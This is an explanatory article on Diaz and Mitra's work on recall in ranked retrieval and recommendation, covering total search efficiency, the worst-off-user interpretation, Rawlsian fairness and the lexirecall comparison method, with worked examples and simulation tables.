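# Diaz and Mitra on recall, robustness and lexicographic evaluation

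## What does recall mean for a ranked list?

Recall is one of the oldest measures in information retrieval, the branch of computer science concerned with finding useful items in large collections. It is the share of the relevant items that a system finds. Its meaning is clear when a system returns a set of documents, but search engines and recommender systems mostly return ranked lists, and researchers have long argued over what recall measures there and whether it is worth measuring. *Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation* (Diaz and Mitra, 2023) proposes that recall shows how well a ranking serves the worst-off person who might have asked for it, and introduces lexirecall, a method for comparing rankings on that basis.

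Fernando Diaz works at Carnegie Mellon University (he did this research at Google) and Bhaskar Mitra at Microsoft in Montréal. Their preprint dates from February 2023. In an early version, they wrote about document search and tested the method on 17 tracks of TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, where research groups run their systems on shared test collections. Michael Ekstrand of Drexel University became an author in the revision of 30 November 2024. The final article, *Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation*, appeared in ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems in April 2025 and covers both recommendation and search.

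### Two rankings, five scores

A ranking system takes a request and ranks the n items in its collection. The request can be a typed query or something the user never put into words, such as a viewing history. To score the ranking, researchers need to know which items could have been useful. At TREC, assessors read documents and mark a document as relevant if any piece of it is, however small. For recommendation, researchers usually judge relevance by what users did. Diaz and colleagues, for instance, treat an item as relevant if the user rated it 4 or higher. The number of relevant items for a request is m.

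Suppose a collection holds 50 documents relevant to a lawsuit, and a search returns a set of 40 documents, 30 of them relevant. Recall is 30/50, or 0.6. Precision, the share of the returned items that are relevant, is 30/40, or 0.75. Researchers report the two together because a system could get perfect recall by returning the whole collection.

A complete ranking contains every relevant item, so its recall over the full list is always 1, which makes recall useless for comparing such rankings. Researchers therefore have to cut the list at some depth or give the positions different weights. In the notation used here, p_1 is the position of the first relevant item, p_2 is the position of the second, and p_m is the position of the last.

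Take a list of ten items, three of them relevant. Ranking A has the relevant items at positions 1, 2 and 9. Ranking B has them at 3, 4 and 5. These are the scores on five common metrics:

| Metric | Definition | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall at k (here k = 5) | share of the m relevant items in the top k positions | 0.667 | 1 |
| R-precision | share of the top m positions that hold relevant items | 0.667 | 0.333 |
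| Reciprocal rank (RR) | 1/p_1 | 1 | 0.333 |
| Average precision (AP) | average of i/p_i over the m relevant items | 0.778 | 0.478 |
| Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) | sum of 1/log2(p_i + 1), divided by the largest sum possible for that m | 0.907 | 0.618 |

AP is the average of the precisions measured from the top of the list down to each relevant item. These precisions are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/9 for A, and 1/3, 2/4 and 3/5 for B.

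So A scores higher on AP, and B on recall at 5. A also scores higher on R-precision, which researchers use as a recall metric and which is recall at k with k set to m, so the disagreement isn't just due to AP mixing precision with recall. If both lists are cut at position 3, A is ahead. They tie at 4, B is ahead from 5 to 8, and they tie again from 9 on. Which ranking has the better "recall" depends on the cutoff, which the term doesn't specify.

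### The case against recall

Cooper (1968), in *Expected search length*, started from the labour that a retrieval system saves its users. He measured how many irrelevant documents a person would have to go through before finding as many relevant ones as they wanted. The number is an expected value because a system might leave some documents tied. The measure therefore depends on how much the person wants. A textbook summary, also headed *Expected search length*, lists the options: one relevant document, some chosen number, all of them, or a given proportion.

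On this view, whether A or B is better depends on how many relevant items a person wants. Someone who wants one or two passes over no irrelevant items in A and two in B, while someone who wants all three passes over six in A and two in B. Diaz and colleagues cite Cooper's objection that recall serves this last person, when most people may be content with fewer relevant items.

Cooper went further in a later paper and held that recall by itself is not a meaningful measure of a system. Soergel replied in *Is User Satisfaction a Hobgoblin?* that Cooper had used the wrong standard. Soergel argued that a system should be judged by how well people perform the task for which they searched, and that their satisfaction is a poor guide to this. By Soergel's standard, recall is unimportant or even harmful in many searches and vital in others.

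The reply also bears on a complaint that Moffat and Zobel (2008) made decades later in *Rank-biased precision for measurement of retrieval effectiveness*. They pointed out that users can't judge recall, so recall is a poor measure of satisfaction, as is AP, which derives from it. That is true of satisfaction, but a doctor who never sees the only report of a dangerous side effect can be satisfied with the search while the patient remains at risk.

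Recommender systems pose a different problem because m is rarely known. Diaz and colleagues report that *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (Herlocker, Konstan and colleagues, 2004) suggested recall may be inappropriate because recommendation data are so sparse. People rate a tiny part of any catalogue, and a film that someone would love but has never rated looks the same in the data as a film they would hate. In the Amazon review data that Diaz and colleagues use, the average user has between 2.3 and 3.1 relevant items, depending on product type. These are probably not all the records or video games on Amazon that such a person would like. A recall score computed from those labels measures how well the system recovers the few items the user happened to rate well.

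Zobel, Moffat and Park (2009) made the most direct attack in *Against recall*, rejecting each of the informal reasons people give for measuring recall in rankings. Their subtitle lists five possible meanings of recall: "persistence, cardinality, density, coverage, or totality". Persistence is how far down the list a user will browse. Cardinality is the number of relevant items found, and coverage is the number of different user intents the list serves. Density concerns how close together the relevant items are. Totality is the retrieval of every relevant item.

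These are different things, as A and B show. B is denser because its relevant items are in a row, while A has six irrelevant items between its second and third relevant ones. A user who stops at position 3 gets two relevant items from A and one from B. Coverage can't be determined from the positions, since it depends on whether the item at position 9 in A serves a need that the first two relevant items don't. B completes the set four positions sooner. A researcher who writes that a system has "good recall" could mean any of these.

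Zobel and colleagues concluded that recall is "indefensible" as a measure of ranked querying. *In Defense of Recall*, a 2009 reply on the blog The Noisy Channel, accepts that they are at least half right and agrees that researchers quantify precision while their concerns about recall stay qualitative. Part of the reason is that recall takes more work to measure. An assessor can compute precision over the first ten results by reading ten documents, but computing recall also requires finding out how many relevant documents are in the rest of the collection.

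The other side also had senior supporters. Stephen Robertson, a Microsoft researcher, opened a 2011 industry event in Glasgow with a talk called "Why Recall Matters". According to The Noisy Channel's *CIKM 2011 Industry Event Stephen Robertson on Why Recall Matters* (2011), he began by describing the time before the web, when at least some researchers thought in terms of sets.

Meanwhile, researchers kept measuring recall. Diaz and colleagues counted 582 full papers published at the ACM Conference on Recommender Systems (RecSys) from 2007 to 2024, of which 189 measured recall in an experiment. That is 32 percent, though they report the average of the yearly shares, which is 30.6 percent. The share varied from year to year, with 15 percent in 2008, 46 percent in 2012 and 41 percent in 2024. If anything, the count is low, because it includes only papers that use the name "recall", and some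 versions of a metric called hit rate are equivalent to it.

Researchers often call a metric "recall-oriented" without defining the term. Some apply it to any metric, such as AP or NDCG, whose computation requires the full set of relevant items. Others base the label on how far down the ranking items still affect the metric. Diaz and colleagues found that some authors call AP recall-oriented and others call it precision-oriented.

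### Choosing totality

Diaz and colleagues accept that recall has several competing meanings and choose totality. This is the natural meaning for people who want everything relevant, such as lawyers searching an archive for evidence, patent searchers, and scholars compiling literature reviews. TREC has run a Total Recall Track for such tasks. Herlocker and colleagues, despite their doubts about the data, also recognised a task they called finding all good items.

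Still, Zobel and colleagues had considered and rejected totality, so choosing it again does not answer them. Diaz and Mitra's answer rests on the worst-off user among all those who might have sent the same request, and it doesn't require any one person to want every item. The definitions below do not depend on this answer.

Diaz and Mitra start from two extreme users. One needs any single relevant item, and precision is about how well the ranking serves that user. The other needs every relevant item, and recall is about how well the ranking serves them. If m of the n ranked items are relevant, the best ranking for the first user has a relevant item at position 1, and the worst has all m at the bottom, so the first is at position n − m + 1. For the second user, the best ranking has the last relevant item at position m, and the worst has it at position n.

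The orientation of a metric is the amount by which its score drops between the best case and the worst. There is a complication. Only one arrangement of relevant positions puts the last relevant item at m, but a great many put it at n, and a metric such as AP scores them differently. Diaz and colleagues therefore move one item and hold the rest still:

- **Recall-orientation:** begin with all m relevant items at the top, then move the last of them from position m to position n.
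- **Precision-orientation:** begin with one relevant item at position 1 and the others at the bottom, then move the first down to position n − m + 1.

Suppose a ranking has ten items, three of them relevant. AP is 1 when the relevant items are at positions 1, 2 and 3, and 0.767 when they are at positions 1, 2 and 10. The recall-orientation of AP is the difference between these scores, 0.233.

To treat many metrics at once, Diaz and colleagues write each as a sum of e(p_i) × z(i, m) over the relevant items, where p_i is the position of the i-th relevant item from the top and m is the number of relevant items. The exposure function e(i) models how likely a user is to reach position i, and it must fall strictly with every step down the list. The function z(i, m) is the weight given to the i-th relevant item. For AP, e(i) = 1/i and z(i, m) = i/m. NDCG's exposure, 1/log2(i + 1), falls more slowly,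 and its weight is the same for every relevant item. Reciprocal rank also has exposure 1/i, but its weight is 1 for the first relevant item and 0 for the rest. Recall at k doesn't fit the class because its exposure stays at 1 down to position k and at 0 below it, instead of falling at every step. R-precision doesn't fit for the same reason.

Applied to a collection of 100,000 items with ten relevant ones, the definitions give these values:

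| Metric | Precision-orientation | Recall-orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal rank | 1.000 | 0 |
| NDCG | 0.207 | 0.050 |
| AP | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Recall at 1000 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| R-precision | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Diaz and colleagues note that the order matches the conventional view that reciprocal rank is the extreme precision metric, NDCG comes next, and AP is grouped with the recall metrics. The table also suggests why people disagree about what to call AP, since on these definitions it is as much a precision metric as a recall metric.

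Recall at 1000 scores no higher than AP on recall orientation, and neither score is high. Both scores fall roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of relevant items, because each item contributes less to the metric's total as m grows. With a hundred relevant items, moving the last one to the bottom of the collection lowers a system's recall at 1000 or AP by about 0.01.

### Total search efficiency

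Reciprocal rank depends only on the position of the first relevant item, and Diaz and colleagues wanted a metric that depends only on the position of the last. One precedent is Cooper's search length for a person who wants every relevant item. It is p_m − m, the number of irrelevant items above the last relevant one (six for A and two for B, as before). Joseph Rocchio had proposed a different measure in 1964, recall error, which is the average position of the relevant items minus the best possible average. Both example rankings get a recall error of 2, because the relevant items' positions add up to 12 in each. Averaging lets the good positions at the top of A offset the bad one at the bottom.

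The new metric keeps the formula e(p_i) × z(i, m) and changes the weight, to 1 for the last relevant item and 0 for all the others. What remains of the sum is a single term:

TSE = e(p_m)

Diaz and colleagues call this total search efficiency. With the exposure function e(i) = 1/i, it is the reciprocal of the last relevant position, just as reciprocal rank is the reciprocal of the first. Ranking A gets 1/9, or 0.111, and ranking B gets 1/5, or 0.2. A different exposure function would change these numbers, but B would still score higher because exposure always falls with depth.

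In the plain sense of the definition, TSE is no more recall-oriented than AP. Moving the last relevant item from position m to position n lowers TSE from 1/m to 1/n, a drop of 1/m − 1/n. AP drops by the same amount. Its last relevant item has weight m/m = 1, which already includes the averaging, so that item's contribution also falls from 1/m to 1/n, and the other terms don't change. For ten items with three relevant, the drop is 0.233 in both cases.

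TSE depends only on the position of the last relevant item, while AP also depends on the positions of the others. A third ranking, with its relevant items at 7, 8 and 9, has the same TSE as A, 0.111, because its last relevant item is in the same position. Its AP is 0.242, compared with 0.778 for A. TSE therefore has a precision-orientation of zero whenever there is more than one relevant item, while AP's is close to 1/m.

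In the figure where Diaz and colleagues plot recall-orientation against m, TSE is a flat line at 1, far above the falling curve for AP. This is because, according to the caption, they rescaled TSE by its lowest and highest possible values for each m. The rescaled score is (e(p_m) − e(n)) / (e(m) − e(n)), which runs from 0 in the worst case to 1 in the best for any m and any exposure function. They did not rescale the other metrics this way, so the gap in the figure is partly due to the rescaling.

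Rescaling explains only part of this difference. If AP is also rescaled by its own lowest and highest values, then for ten items with three relevant, moving the last relevant item from position 3 to position 10 changes AP by about 30 percent of its range and TSE by its whole range. In a large collection, the figure for AP is close to 1/m, because AP averages over all m relevant items, while TSE depends only on the last one.

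The rescaling doesn't change the order of two rankings of the same request, such as A and B, but it matters when researchers average over many requests. Diaz and colleagues object to the usual metrics because requests with few relevant items can dominate an average, and they want a metric that is well calibrated across values of m. Raw TSE with exposure 1/i has the same fault. A perfect ranking scores 0.333 when there are three relevant items and 0.01 when there are a hundred, so the second request barely affects an average of the raw scores.

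## Why would recall show how a ranking serves its worst-off user?

Total search efficiency (TSE), the exposure of the last relevant item in a ranking, seems to measure how well the ranking serves people who want every relevant item. Diaz and colleagues argue that it also measures how well the ranking serves the worst-off person among all those who might have sent the same request, and that this person wants only one item, the relevant item ranked last.

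### One request, many users

Someone who searches for "salsa" may want a recipe or a dance, but the query is identical either way. Recommenders face the same problem. A person who has watched *Jaws* and *Piranha* may like horror at sea or horror films from the 1970s. A listener who has saved Black Sabbath and Bach may want metal as "study music" one day and classical another, so the "users" behind a request can include one person at different times.

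Diaz and colleagues hold that people's needs differ even within one topic, not only when a query's words are ambiguous. An assessor marks a document as relevant if it is about the right subject. Whether it helps a particular reader, which the information scientist Harter called psychological relevance, depends on what that reader already knows. A scholar writing a literature review gains nothing from an article she has already read. In a lawsuit, one document among hundreds on the topic may settle the case, or several may prove a point only when a lawyer reads them together. Someone who has just heard a song may be tired of it, or may want to hear nothing else.

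A relevance label means only that an item has some chance of being useful to a person who sends the request. Diaz and colleagues don't know which relevant items each person would find useful, so they count every non-empty subset of those items as a possible user. Each of the m relevant items is either in a subset or out of it, so there are 2^m − 1 possible users after excluding the empty subset. Three relevant items give seven possible users, and ten give 1,023.

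This is finer than the usual measure of diversity, which checks whether a list covers various categories. Such a check can show that a list of books neglects Spanish readers, but not that it neglects a Spanish reader who has already read all the Spanish books near the top.

### The worst-off of seven users

Call the three relevant items X, Y and Z, and suppose that rankings A and B both have them in that order: at positions 1, 2 and 9 in A, and at 3, 4 and 5 in B. These are the AP scores for all seven possible users:

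| The user wants | AP in A | AP in B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.333 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Z | 0.111 | 0.2 |
| X and Y | 1 | 0.417 |
| X and Z | 0.611 | 0.367 |
| Y and Z | 0.361 | 0.325 |
| X, Y and Z | 0.778 | 0.478 |

The user who wants only Z has the lowest score in both rankings, 0.111 in A and 0.2 in B. These scores are the rankings' TSE values. The user who wants all three items does much better, and has the highest score in B.

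This matters for interpreting recall as totality. A user who wants everything and a user who wants only Z must both read down the list to Z. AP gives the first user credit for X and Y along the way, but gives the second user none for those items. TSE measures how far both must read, but it equals the AP score only for the user who wants Z alone.

Diaz and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Write μ(π, u) for the score of user u in ranking π. Then

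min over u of μ(π, u) = e(p_m) = TSE.

The metric must have the form e(p_i) × z(i, m), summed over the relevant items, and it must meet two conditions:

- **Top-heaviness:** for every j from 0 to m − 1, Σ_{i=1..m} e(p_i) z(i, m) ≥ Σ_{i=j+1..m} e(p_i) z(i − j, m − j). In words, if a user stops wanting the j highest-ranked of their items, their score can't rise.
- **z(1, 1) = 1:** a user who wants a single item gets a score equal to the exposure of that item's position.

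To prove this, let q be the position of the lowest-ranked item that a given user wants. Top-heaviness means that dropping the user's other items can't raise the score, so the original score is at least e(q) × z(1, 1), which is e(q). Position q is no further down than p_m, and exposure falls with depth, so e(q) is at least e(p_m). No user can therefore score below e(p_m), and the user who wants only the last relevant item scores exactly that. In B, for example, the user who wants X and Y scores 0.417. If they wanted only Y, they would score 0.25, which is still above the minimum of 0.2.

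The condition on z(1, 1) only sets the scale. With another positive constant in place of 1, the lowest score would be that constant times TSE, and rankings would keep the same order. The theorem depends on top-heaviness. If a metric instead added up the exposures of the items a user wants and divided by the square of their number, the user who wants all three items would score 0.087 in B, below the 0.2 of the user who wants only Z, and the theorem would fail. AP, NDCG and reciprocal rank all meet both conditions.

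Reciprocal rank is a surprising member of that list because it depends only on the first item found. Its lowest value across the seven users is still 0.111 in A and 0.2 in B. The link to recall comes from looking for the worst-off user, whichever of these metrics is used.

The theorem also saves a lot of computation. A request with 50 relevant items has more than 10^15 possible users, but finding the worst-off one requires checking only one position in the ranking.

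### What if nobody wants just one item?

The proof needs only m of the 2^m − 1 users, those who each want a single relevant item, because any of these items could be the last in some ranking.

Suppose that everyone needs at least two items. The worst-off user in both rankings is now the one who wants Y and Z, with an AP of 0.361 in A and 0.325 in B, so A replaces B as the better ranking for the worst-off user. The same happens with NDCG (0.571 against 0.501) and reciprocal rank (0.5 against 0.25). This user finds Y at position 2 in A, which outweighs the long search for Z.

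B would still do better than A if users got no value from finding only some of the items they want. Each user's score would then be the exposure of the lowest-ranked item they want, so anyone who wants Z would get 0.111 from A and 0.2 from B, whatever else they want. The case for TSE therefore depends on there being users who want a single item or have no use for a partial result.

The examples that Diaz and colleagues give support the assumption of single-item users in some settings. A patent examiner who has read every relevant patent but one needs only that one, and a lawyer whose case depends on a single document needs only that document. But the assumption doesn't fit documents that prove a point only when read together, since a lawyer who has none of them has no use for just one. It doesn't fit near-duplicates either. If Z repeats what X contains, anyone whom Z would satisfy has already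 got what they needed from X, so no user wants Z but not X. TSE would still give A a lower score for putting Z at position 9.

Diaz and colleagues call their set of users conservative because it includes everyone the system could satisfy. They accept that they can't validate the method with behavioural data or user studies, because it gives weight to needs that are rare in such data, so they rely on conceptual and theoretical arguments instead. No log of past searches can prove that a possible user doesn't exist, but logs could show how often people who have already seen X and Y come back to look for Z. That would tell a researcher whether single-item users are common in patent search or in music recommendation, where the answers may well differ.

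### How often do other metrics agree?

If one accepts the full set of users, it is natural to ask whether the usual metrics already pick the ranking that is better for the worst-off one. Diaz and colleagues simulated 10,000 requests for each of four collection sizes. Each request had between 5 and 50 relevant items and a pair of random rankings. They counted how often each metric put the two rankings in the same order as the worst-off user's score did:

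| Items in the collection | TSE | AP | NDCG | Recall at 1000 | R-precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.535 | 0.000 | 0.285 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.552 | 0.549 | 0.420 | 0.077 |
| 100,000 | 1.000 | 0.554 | 0.555 | 0.179 | 0.008 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.000 | 0.547 | 0.554 | 0.026 | 0.001 |

A random choice agrees about half the time. The theorem guarantees TSE's perfect agreement, so the informative columns are those for AP and NDCG, which do only slightly better than chance. Both include the last relevant item, but it contributes little to the total. They also benefit because positions in a ranking constrain one another. If the first relevant item is far down, the last must be further down still.

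Diaz and colleagues describe the recall metrics as worse than random, but recall at 1000 scores so poorly mostly because ties count as failures to agree. In a collection of 1,000 items, recall at 1000 is always 1, so every pair of rankings ties. In a collection of a million, a random ranking seldom has any relevant item in the top 1,000, and both rankings score zero in roughly 95 percent of pairs. In the remaining pairs, recall at 1000 agrees with the worst case about half the time. It therefore provides almost no information about the worst-off user here, but it isn't systematically biased towards the wrong ranking.

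The rankings are also random, whereas real systems put many relevant items near the top. The simulation shows that AP need not track the worst case, but finding out how closely it does in practice requires a test on real systems.

### Average users and worst-off users

Choosing B over A means accepting lower scores for six of the seven possible users in the table. If all seven are equally likely, the average AP is 0.623 for A and 0.338 for B. B wins only because its worst-off user gets 0.2, compared with 0.111 in A.

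Diaz and colleagues point out that ordinary metrics already reflect a choice about how to weigh different users. Stephen Robertson had shown that AP is the expected precision over a population of users who want different numbers of relevant items, and Ben Carterette extended this kind of reading to a large class of metrics. Anyone who ranks systems by such an average adopts average utilitarianism, the view that the best option is the one with the highest average welfare. People whose needs are rare in the data, or improbable in the metric's model of users, then barely affect the result.

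As an alternative, they draw on the political philosopher John Rawls, who wrote in *A Theory of Justice* that larger benefits for many people do not justify sacrifices that a few must bear. His difference principle allows inequalities only if they improve the position of the least advantaged. Diaz and colleagues apply this principle to a ranking by asking how much the ranking is worth to its worst-off user.

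We can't use the difference principle to choose between A and B until we specify the population of users. In Robertson's population, one user wants one relevant item, another wants any two and another wants all three. Their precisions are 1, 1 and 0.333 in A, and 0.333, 0.5 and 0.6 in B. The lowest value is 0.333 in both, so A and B tie under the difference principle. The preference for B comes from combining the principle with the claim that someone may want only Z.

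It also comes from taking "worst-off" to mean a single individual. According to *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006), Rawls meant the total or average benefit to a least advantaged group, which includes more than the very worst-off. If the group is the two lowest-scoring users out of seven, their average is 0.236 in A and 0.225 in B, so A wins. The same work also gives Diaz and colleagues some support. It finds that if preferences must never run in a circle, several plausible ways to define the group lead back to something close to an individual rule, although a group defined by a cut-off in benefits still allows a good deal of aggregation.

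The seven users could be actual people or guesses about one person. If thousands of people type "salsa", a ranking distributes benefits among them, and it makes sense to ask whether it does so fairly. If one person sends a request and the system doesn't know what they want, the seven "users" are hypotheses about that person, and choosing the ranking with the best worst case is a cautious way to deal with uncertainty. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, insisted that the fairness criterion and the rule for uncertainty are "two very different things" and gave reasons for the first that didn't depend on the second. His reasons therefore apply much better to the crowd that types "salsa" than to a recommender guessing what one listener would like to hear.

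Rawls's principles concern something much larger than a crowd of users, which he called the basic structure of society. The Prindle Institute (2026) lists its parts as the constitution, an independent judiciary, legally recognised forms of property, the economic structure and the family. Rawls described the difference principle as a macro principle and not a micro one, whereas ranking search results is a micro decision.

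Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI increasingly shapes how the basic structure operates, so egalitarian norms apply to AI systems used there. Westerstrand (2025), in *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems*, would give some of the basic structure's responsibilities to private companies that provide influential technologies. These arguments are plausible for a search engine that most of a country uses, or for a site that ranks job applicants. But Diaz and colleagues also test their method on BeerAdvocate ratings, and it's harder to see how the arguments apply to a beer recommender.

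A system can also apply the principle to every request and still leave the worst-off user with less overall than another system would. *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) raises this problem for algorithms in general. Suppose Ana and Ben both send the same two requests. One system gives Ana 0.2 and Ben 0.3 each time. Another gives Ana 0.1 and Ben 0.9 on one request, and the reverse on the other. The first system is better for the worst-off user on each request, but over both requests it gives Ana 0.4 and Ben 0.6, while the second gives each of them 1.0. The person a ranking serves worst also need not be disadvantaged in any other way. For example, the searcher who can't find the last patent may be a well-paid lawyer.

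None of this affects the theorem, which is about numbers. Diaz and colleagues also argue that people whom a system keeps serving badly may leave it or damage its reputation, which is a reason a utilitarian could accept.

### Providers and equal exposure

Rankings also affect the people whose items are in them, such as musicians, sellers and job applicants. Diaz and colleagues call these people providers, and measure what each gets from a ranking by adding up the exposure of their relevant items. They again treat every non-empty subset of the relevant items as a possible provider, and prove that the worst-off provider's total is TSE. The proof doesn't assume top-heaviness. Every exposure is positive, so the smallest possible total comes from a single item, and the smallest exposure of any relevant item is e(p_m). In A, the provider with only Z gets 0.111, and one with all three items would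 get 1.611.

The single-item assumption is much safer here than it was for users. On a dating site or in a list of job applicants, each item is one person, so the worst-off relevant person is the one ranked lowest. The assumption is less safe for music, where one owner can have several items. If one label owns X and another owns Y and Z, the worse-off label gets 0.611 in A and 0.333 in B, so A is better. Diaz and colleagues answer that owners' preferences may not be public even when ownership is, since a label may care about the exposure of one song in particular.

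Most research on fair ranking also concerns providers, but it usually aims at equal exposure. Diaz and colleagues trace this aim to strict egalitarianism, the view that people should have equal shares, which is a different view from Rawls's. Suppose one system puts the only two relevant items at positions 1 and 2, giving their providers exposure of 1 and 0.5. Another puts them at positions 9 and 10 and tosses a coin for the order, so each provider can expect 0.106. The second system is fairer if only equality of exposure counts. Rawls's difference principle favours the first because its worse-off provider gets 0.5, which is more than either provider can expect from the second.

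A single fixed ranking can't give two items equal exposure, because exposure falls with each position down the ranking. Researchers who want equal exposure therefore study systems that randomize their rankings, or they average exposure over many rankings. Randomizing can also help the worst-off user. The best any ranking can do with two relevant items, X and Y, is to put them in the top two positions. If X always comes first, the user who wants only X has an AP of 1, the user who wants only Y has 0.5, and the user who wants both has 1. If the system tosses a coin for the order, the users who want only X or only Y each expect (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, and the user who wants both still gets 1. The lowest expected score rises from 0.5 to 0.75. With ten relevant items in random order at the top, it rises from 0.1 to 0.293.

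Diaz and colleagues prove that choosing uniformly at random among the optimal rankings never lowers the worst-off user's expected score. The user who is worst-off under randomization has an average score at least as high as their score in the ranking that serves them worst, which is at least as high as the lowest score of any user in that ranking. That lowest score is e(m) in every optimal ranking, because each has its last relevant item at position m. The gain is only in expected scores, though. After each coin toss, the list still has one item at position 2, and a person who searches once and wants that item gets 0.5. TSE computed for each list shown is always 0.5, so it doesn't reflect the improvement.

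## How are rankings compared when their worst-off users tie, and does the method work?

Total search efficiency (TSE) scores a ranking by the exposure of its last relevant item. But most systems return only the top of their ranking, which usually leaves out some relevant items. At TREC's 2004 Robust track, the average request had 70 relevant documents, and systems returned about 914 documents per request. On average, only about 41 of the returned documents were relevant, according to *Best-Case Retrieval Evaluation* (Diaz, 2023). If two systems each miss a relevant document, each leaves some user with nothing, so their worst-off users tie.

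### Where to put the missing items

To score an incomplete list, researchers have to assign positions to the relevant items that the system didn't return. Diaz and colleagues put them at the bottom of the collection and call this pessimistic imputation. In a collection of 1,000 items, one missing item gets position 1,000, and two missing items get positions 999 and 1,000.

Optimistic imputation puts the missing items just after the end of the list. A system could then get a perfect score by returning nothing, because its m missing items would take positions 1 to m. Pessimistic imputation prevents this. It also fits the usual way of computing AP, which gives no credit for items that a system didn't return.

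The drawback of TSE is that it constantly produces ties. Any two systems that each miss at least one relevant item have their last relevant item at position n, so they tie. Sometimes no system can avoid missing relevant items. In the 2022 document task of TREC's Deep Learning track, the average request had 1,246 relevant documents, and systems returned about 99.

Ties are rare when rankings are complete. Two random rankings of 1,000 items, ten of them relevant, have the same TSE about 0.5 percent of the time. But if each system returns only the top half of its ranking, a list has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing all ten relevant items, so nearly every pair ties.

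### Leximin and lexirecall

Social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's interests into one decision, has a standard way to break such ties. Leximin, which the economist Amartya Sen proposed in 1970, first compares the worst-off person under each option. If they are equally well off, it compares the second-worst-off, then the third, and so on until it finds a difference. If one option gives three people 1, 4 and 9 units of some good and another gives them 1, 5 and 6, the second option wins because its second-worst-off person gets 5 units instead of 4.

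Lexirecall applies leximin to rankings by comparing the positions of their relevant items from the bottom up. Ranking π beats ranking π′ if p_i < p′_i, where i is the largest index at which these positions differ.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 items, four of them relevant. After pessimistic imputation, ranking C has its relevant items at positions 2, 3, 8 and 1,000, and ranking D has them at 1, 9, 999 and 1,000. The rankings tie on their lowest-ranked relevant item. The next one up is at position 8 in C and 999 in D, so C wins. The comparison stops there, so D's relevant item in first place doesn't affect the result.

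C beats D simply because it returned three relevant items and D returned two. If two lists are the same length, the one with more relevant items always wins, wherever those items are ranked, because at some point in the comparison it has a returned item where the other list has a missing one. If both lists have the same number of relevant items, lexirecall compares the positions of the lowest relevant item in each and, if those tie, moves to the next one up. Lexirecall is therefore equivalent to recall at k, where k is the length of the list, plus a rule for breaking ties.

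Lexirecall can order lists in a way that many people would reject. Suppose there are four relevant items. One list of 100 has three of them in the top three positions and misses the fourth, and another has all four at positions 97 to 100. Lexirecall and recall at 100 both rank the second list higher, although its AP is about 0.03 and the first list's is about 0.75.

It also weakens the link to totality, or finding every relevant item. For any one request, recall at 100 and precision at 100 put rankings in the same order, because both count the relevant items in the top 100 and divide by a constant. If a request has 1,246 relevant documents and each system returns 100, lexirecall ranks the list with fewer irrelevant documents higher, which most researchers would call precision.

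The comparison is fair only if the lists are the same length. Diaz and colleagues prove that adding an irrelevant item to the end of a list doesn't change its standing, and that adding a relevant one improves it. A system can therefore gain, and never loses, by returning more items.

### Why comparing m positions is enough

Formally, lexirecall applies leximin to the scores of all 2^m − 1 possible users. Diaz and colleagues prove that comparing the m positions gives the same result.

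To see why, take ranking A from before, with relevant items X, Y and Z at positions 1, 2 and 9, and a ranking E with the same items at 7, 8 and 9. These are the users' AP scores:

| The user wants | AP in A | AP in E |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Y and Z | 0.361 | 0.174 |
| X | 1 | 0.143 |
| X and Y | 1 | 0.196 |
| X and Z | 0.611 | 0.183 |
| X, Y and Z | 0.778 | 0.242 |

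Let k be the largest index at which the positions differ. Here k is 2, the index of Y. The proof sorts users by what they want:

- **Only items below the k-th:** these users score the same in both rankings, so they cancel out. Here, this is the user who wants only Z.
- **The k-th item and nothing above it:** these users score higher in the ranking that has the k-th item higher up, because none of the other items they want has moved. Here, they are the users who want Y, or Y and Z.
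- **At least one item above the k-th:** in either ranking, each of these users scores at least as well as some user whose highest-ranked wanted item is the k-th. To find that user, drop the wanted items above the k-th and add the k-th if it isn't already there. Top-heaviness, the condition used in the proof about TSE, ensures that this can't raise the score. For example, the user who wants X and Z scores 0.611 in A and 0.183 in E, while the user who wants Y and Z scores 0.361 and 0.174.

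The lowest score left after cancelling therefore belongs to someone who wants the k-th item and nothing above it. All such users do better in A, so leximin ranks A higher. The deciding scores are 0.361 in A and 0.125 in E. They belong to different users, since leximin compares the second-worst-off user in each ranking, who needn't be the same person.

Lemma C.3 has a misprint in both the preprint and the published article. It defines k as the smallest index at which the rankings differ, but the proof requires the largest such index, as in the main definition of lexirecall.

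Because only positions matter, the comparison gives the same result whether users' scores are computed with AP, NDCG or reciprocal rank. Diaz and colleagues also prove that lexirecall gives the leximin order for providers.

Lexirecall has two related methods. Diaz and Andres Ferraro's recall-paired preference (2022) covers the average case by checking, for each i from 1 to m, which ranking reaches its i-th relevant item sooner, then averaging the results. Lexiprecision, which Diaz introduced in 2023, covers the best case. It compares the first relevant items, as reciprocal rank does, and moves down the list only to break ties. The earlier ranking B has relevant items at positions 3, 4 and 5. A beats it on lexiprecision at the first comparison and on recall-paired preference by two levels to one, but B wins on lexirecall.

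### Fewer ties, but no convenient score

Diaz and colleagues derive the probability that two random complete rankings tie. Lexirecall ties only if all the relevant positions match, and TSE ties if the last one does:

Pr(lexirecall tie) = 1 / C(n, m)

Pr(TSE tie) = Σ_{i=m..n} C(i − 1, m − 1)² / C(n, m)²

Here C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m positions out of n. For ten items with three relevant, there are 120 ways. Lexirecall ties with probability 1/120, or about 0.008, compared with 0.20 for TSE. For the older metrics, the probability is 0.36 for recall at 5 and 0.39 for R-precision.

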